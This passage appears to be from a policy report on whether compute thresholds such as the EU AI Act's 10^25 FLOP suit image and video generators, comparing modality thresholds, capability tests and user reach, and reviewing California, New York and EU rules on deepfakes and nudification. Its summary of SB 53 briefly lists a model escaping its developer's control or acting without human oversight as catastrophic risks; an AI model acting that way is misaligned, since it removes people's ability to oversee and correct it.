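| Separate thresholds by modality | Only if the image threshold is near 10^22 FLOP | Depends on the video threshold | Depends on how the rule treats mixed training |
| Tests of reasoning and technical knowledge | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Tests for a specific media harm | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
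| One million monthly users | Hard to establish | If it is popular | Almost certainly |

#### A higher general threshold

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be the simplest change. The video generator would then fall below it, and no one would have to define what counts as a video generator. Several language models on Epoch AI's list, including GPT-4o, would also fall below it.

The relief might not last. Under the earlier assumptions, a company with 100,000 H100 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, at a rental cost of roughly $140 million. Companies can afford that for a model they prioritize, though the cuts to Sora and Grok Imagine suggest that they don't always prioritize video. The open image model would stay below any plausible threshold.

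#### Separate thresholds by modality

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a lower compute threshold for one kind of data. The general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10^23. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because much smaller models of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

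This precedent supports a lower threshold where each FLOP adds more danger. For video, the evidence so far supports a higher threshold or none. A low image threshold would need a different justification, such as intimate-image abuse. It would have to be near 10^22 FLOP to include the open image model, and it would then cover a large share of the serious image generators released since 2022, most of which nobody has linked to any particular abuse.

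The EU could probably take this route. The European Commission wrote in its December 2024 questions and answers that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one, and Annex XIII already mentions thresholds for each modality.

ESM3, a protein model, shows how a rule built around language can go wrong. It works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and it can design the rest of a protein from a part supplied by the user. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. This rating is subjective, and other researchers cited in the paper think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

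Even if the rating is right, the systemic-risk duties do not clearly apply to ESM3. They cover only general-purpose models, and the Commission's indicative criterion requires that a model can generate language, or images or video from text, none of which ESM3 produces. But Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the input and output types to consider, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind.

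The paper proposes four remedies: designating ESM3 under a broad reading of "general-purpose", revising the guidelines, amending the Act so that a model can be classified as posing systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other laws such as export controls. It recommends combining designation with revised guidelines, because amending the Act would take a long time.

ESM3, a protein model with a plausible connection to biological weapons, probably falls outside the duties, even though the large video generator, which has no such connection, is automatically subject to them. This is a good argument for taking modality into account.

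The ESM3 case is a weaker argument for choosing a separate compute figure. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. Its own numbers do not support this:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

The higher figure fits the largest version much better. That version has 98 billion parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or more if the developer repeated some of the data. If the higher figure does belong to the largest version, the American threshold of 10^23 would have covered that model, which people can use only through a service with safety filters, and missed the small one, which anyone can download. A separate threshold for open image models could fail in the same way.

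Models trained on both text and images are also difficult to classify. If a tenth of the chatbot's training compute went into image tokens, that tenth would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as was used to train the entire video generator. A rule for models trained "primarily" on images would not cover this compute, but a rule that counted all compute spent on images would. Under the first rule, a developer could also move a video generator into another category by adding text to its training data.

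#### Capability tests

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability. US law on children's products works this way, limiting lead to 100 parts per million and requiring laboratory tests.

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient. The final bill replaced the test with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of over $100 million.

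Suitable tests of technical knowledge and hacking already exist for the chatbot. The video generator would do badly on most of them, which is the right result if the concern is weapons or cyberattacks. Manipulation is much harder to test because the outcome depends on the audience and the story. A developer would have to measure how many people, preferably including professional analysts, believed the clips in a realistic setting.

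Bommasani and colleagues mention a model's performance at generating child sexual abuse material as a possible measure of risk, but producing such material is a crime in most countries, even for a test. Testers can use substitutes, such as checking whether a model will undress a fictional adult. The open image model might pass such a test when its developer releases it and fail it a week later, after someone else has retrained it.

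Regulators can't use a test of the finished model to impose security rules on its training run, because the run is already over. This objection is serious if the model could be dangerous when stolen, but weak if the main danger is what the public does with it after release.

#### Reach

A trigger based on the number of users fits the harms of hosted generators better than one based on compute. Grok's image editor did so much damage partly because X already had an audience. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Annex XIII already takes registered users into account.

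When a large platform adds a generator to a service people already use, the company knows its audience in advance. The usual objection to rules based on reach, that nobody knows a model's reach before release, therefore applies mainly to new apps. A rule could take effect when a platform decides to add the tool. The Digital Services Act already does this by requiring a risk assessment before a platform adds features that would critically change its risks.

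Reach is a poor criterion for open models, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, because their developers may not know how many people use them. It can also miss many small services whose combined harm is large. Even the ten most visited nudify sites averaged under 4 million visits each in October 2026, and one person can visit many times.

None of these triggers suits all three models. Compute, followed by capability tests, is a reasonable way to identify the chatbot. Reach is a better reason to scrutinize a popular video generator. For the open image model, it makes more sense to regulate the services people build with it.

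### How California and New York divide the problem

California now uses a compute threshold to regulate catastrophic risks and an audience-size threshold to regulate synthetic media. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

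SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
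- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

Sexual deepfakes and copyright infringement are clearly outside this definition. Even a fake video that started a bank run would probably be outside it, because a person would have directed the deception. The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader, since it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also relied mainly on a threshold of 10^26 operations, with a training cost above $100 million. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

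California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users, regardless of the compute used to train them. These companies must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for detecting the company's own output. The law was due to apply from January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to August.

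The video generator in the example would be too small for SB 53, but its provider would have to mark its clips once it had enough users. The chatbot is large enough for SB 53 regardless of its developer's revenue, which affects only whether the fullest duties apply. It would also fall under the AI Transparency Act once it had enough users. The open image model would fall outside both laws, though a popular service built with it would have to mark its output. This division matches the evidence on media harms better than a single threshold does, although marking content is a fairly weak remedy for someone whose face appears in a sexual video.

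### EU rules that ignore compute

The EU has also begun to regulate synthetic media without reference to training compute. The rules that matter most for generators are the ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content.

#### The ban on nudification and child abuse material

Regulation 2026/1744, the legal text of the AI Omnibus, added the ban to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers selling, providing or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

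A general-purpose generator can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it for this use. As Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out, the provider is in breach in either of two situations:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

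Under the ban, good filters can therefore determine whether a product is lawful, whereas a provider contesting its model's systemic-risk classification under the 10^25 presumption cannot rely on them. The ban's approach seems better suited to intimate-image abuse, because the same model can be fairly safe in one product and very harmful in another.

The providers of the video generator and the chatbot would both need effective safeguards, because users will try to make sexual images of real people. A nudify site built on the open image model would be illegal whatever the model's size, because the site's purpose is to undress people in images.

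It is less clear whether the ban covers whoever published the open model. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of model parameters may not count as a system until someone adds software that people can use. If the model makes such images only after retraining, the publisher could also argue that the retraining is a significant modification, although one person may be able to do it in a few days on a single chip. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation could still change.

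The ban covers deployers who use a system to make this material, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, which is mostly a matter for criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. That is more than twice the maximum for breaches of the general-purpose model rules. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small companies the lower, so a nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. Removal from search results and app stores may threaten such a business more than the fine.

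Enforcement is also divided. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that the AI Office alone supervises systems built into very large platforms, and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore supervise Grok on X. A national authority would usually supervise a small site that uses someone else's model, but many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. Only eight member states had named a single point of contact by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission says individuals can also enforce the ban directly in court, without waiting for a regulator.

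#### Marking synthetic content

Article 50 requires providers of generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Open-source systems are not exempt, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* points out. An exception covers tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

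These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, 高 reports. OpenAI, one of the signatories, combines Content Credentials, a signed record of where a file came from, with SynthID, a watermark in the content itself.

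Using both a signed record and a watermark makes sense because they fail in different ways. A screenshot loses the signed record but may preserve the watermark, which is useful only to someone with the right detector. Neither helps much with the open image model, since a person who runs it at home can usually switch off the code that adds the mark.

Labels saying an image is artificial also do almost nothing for a person shown in a sexual deepfake, which is why the EU needed the separate ban. Marks are more useful against political fakes and forged news, although the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that a deepfake still has some influence on people who have been clearly warned about it.

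### Where the review of the 10^25 threshold stands

The European Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act. It can adjust the figure or add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a measure that amends specified details of a law. The Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

Pressure to revise the threshold has been growing since 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

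A higher threshold would do little for European companies that specialize in image generation. The image models with known training compute are so far below 10^25 FLOP that a company such as Germany's Black Forest Labs probably has no systemic-risk duties now. Among media-generation companies, a higher threshold would mainly help the few, mostly American or Chinese, that can afford to train the largest video models.

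In February 2026, the review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The list gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. For generators, these priorities may be the wrong way round, because a new figure would not settle whether the Commission should compare a video model with other video models or with chatbots.

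Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months. The AI Omnibus entered into force in July without changing the duties for general-purpose models. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold, so 10^25 FLOP still applies to every modality.

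Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. These reviews would be a good time to ask for evidence on each modality. If video developers had to report how their models' abilities changed with compute, the Commission could use those measurements to set a separate threshold for video or decide that video does not need one.
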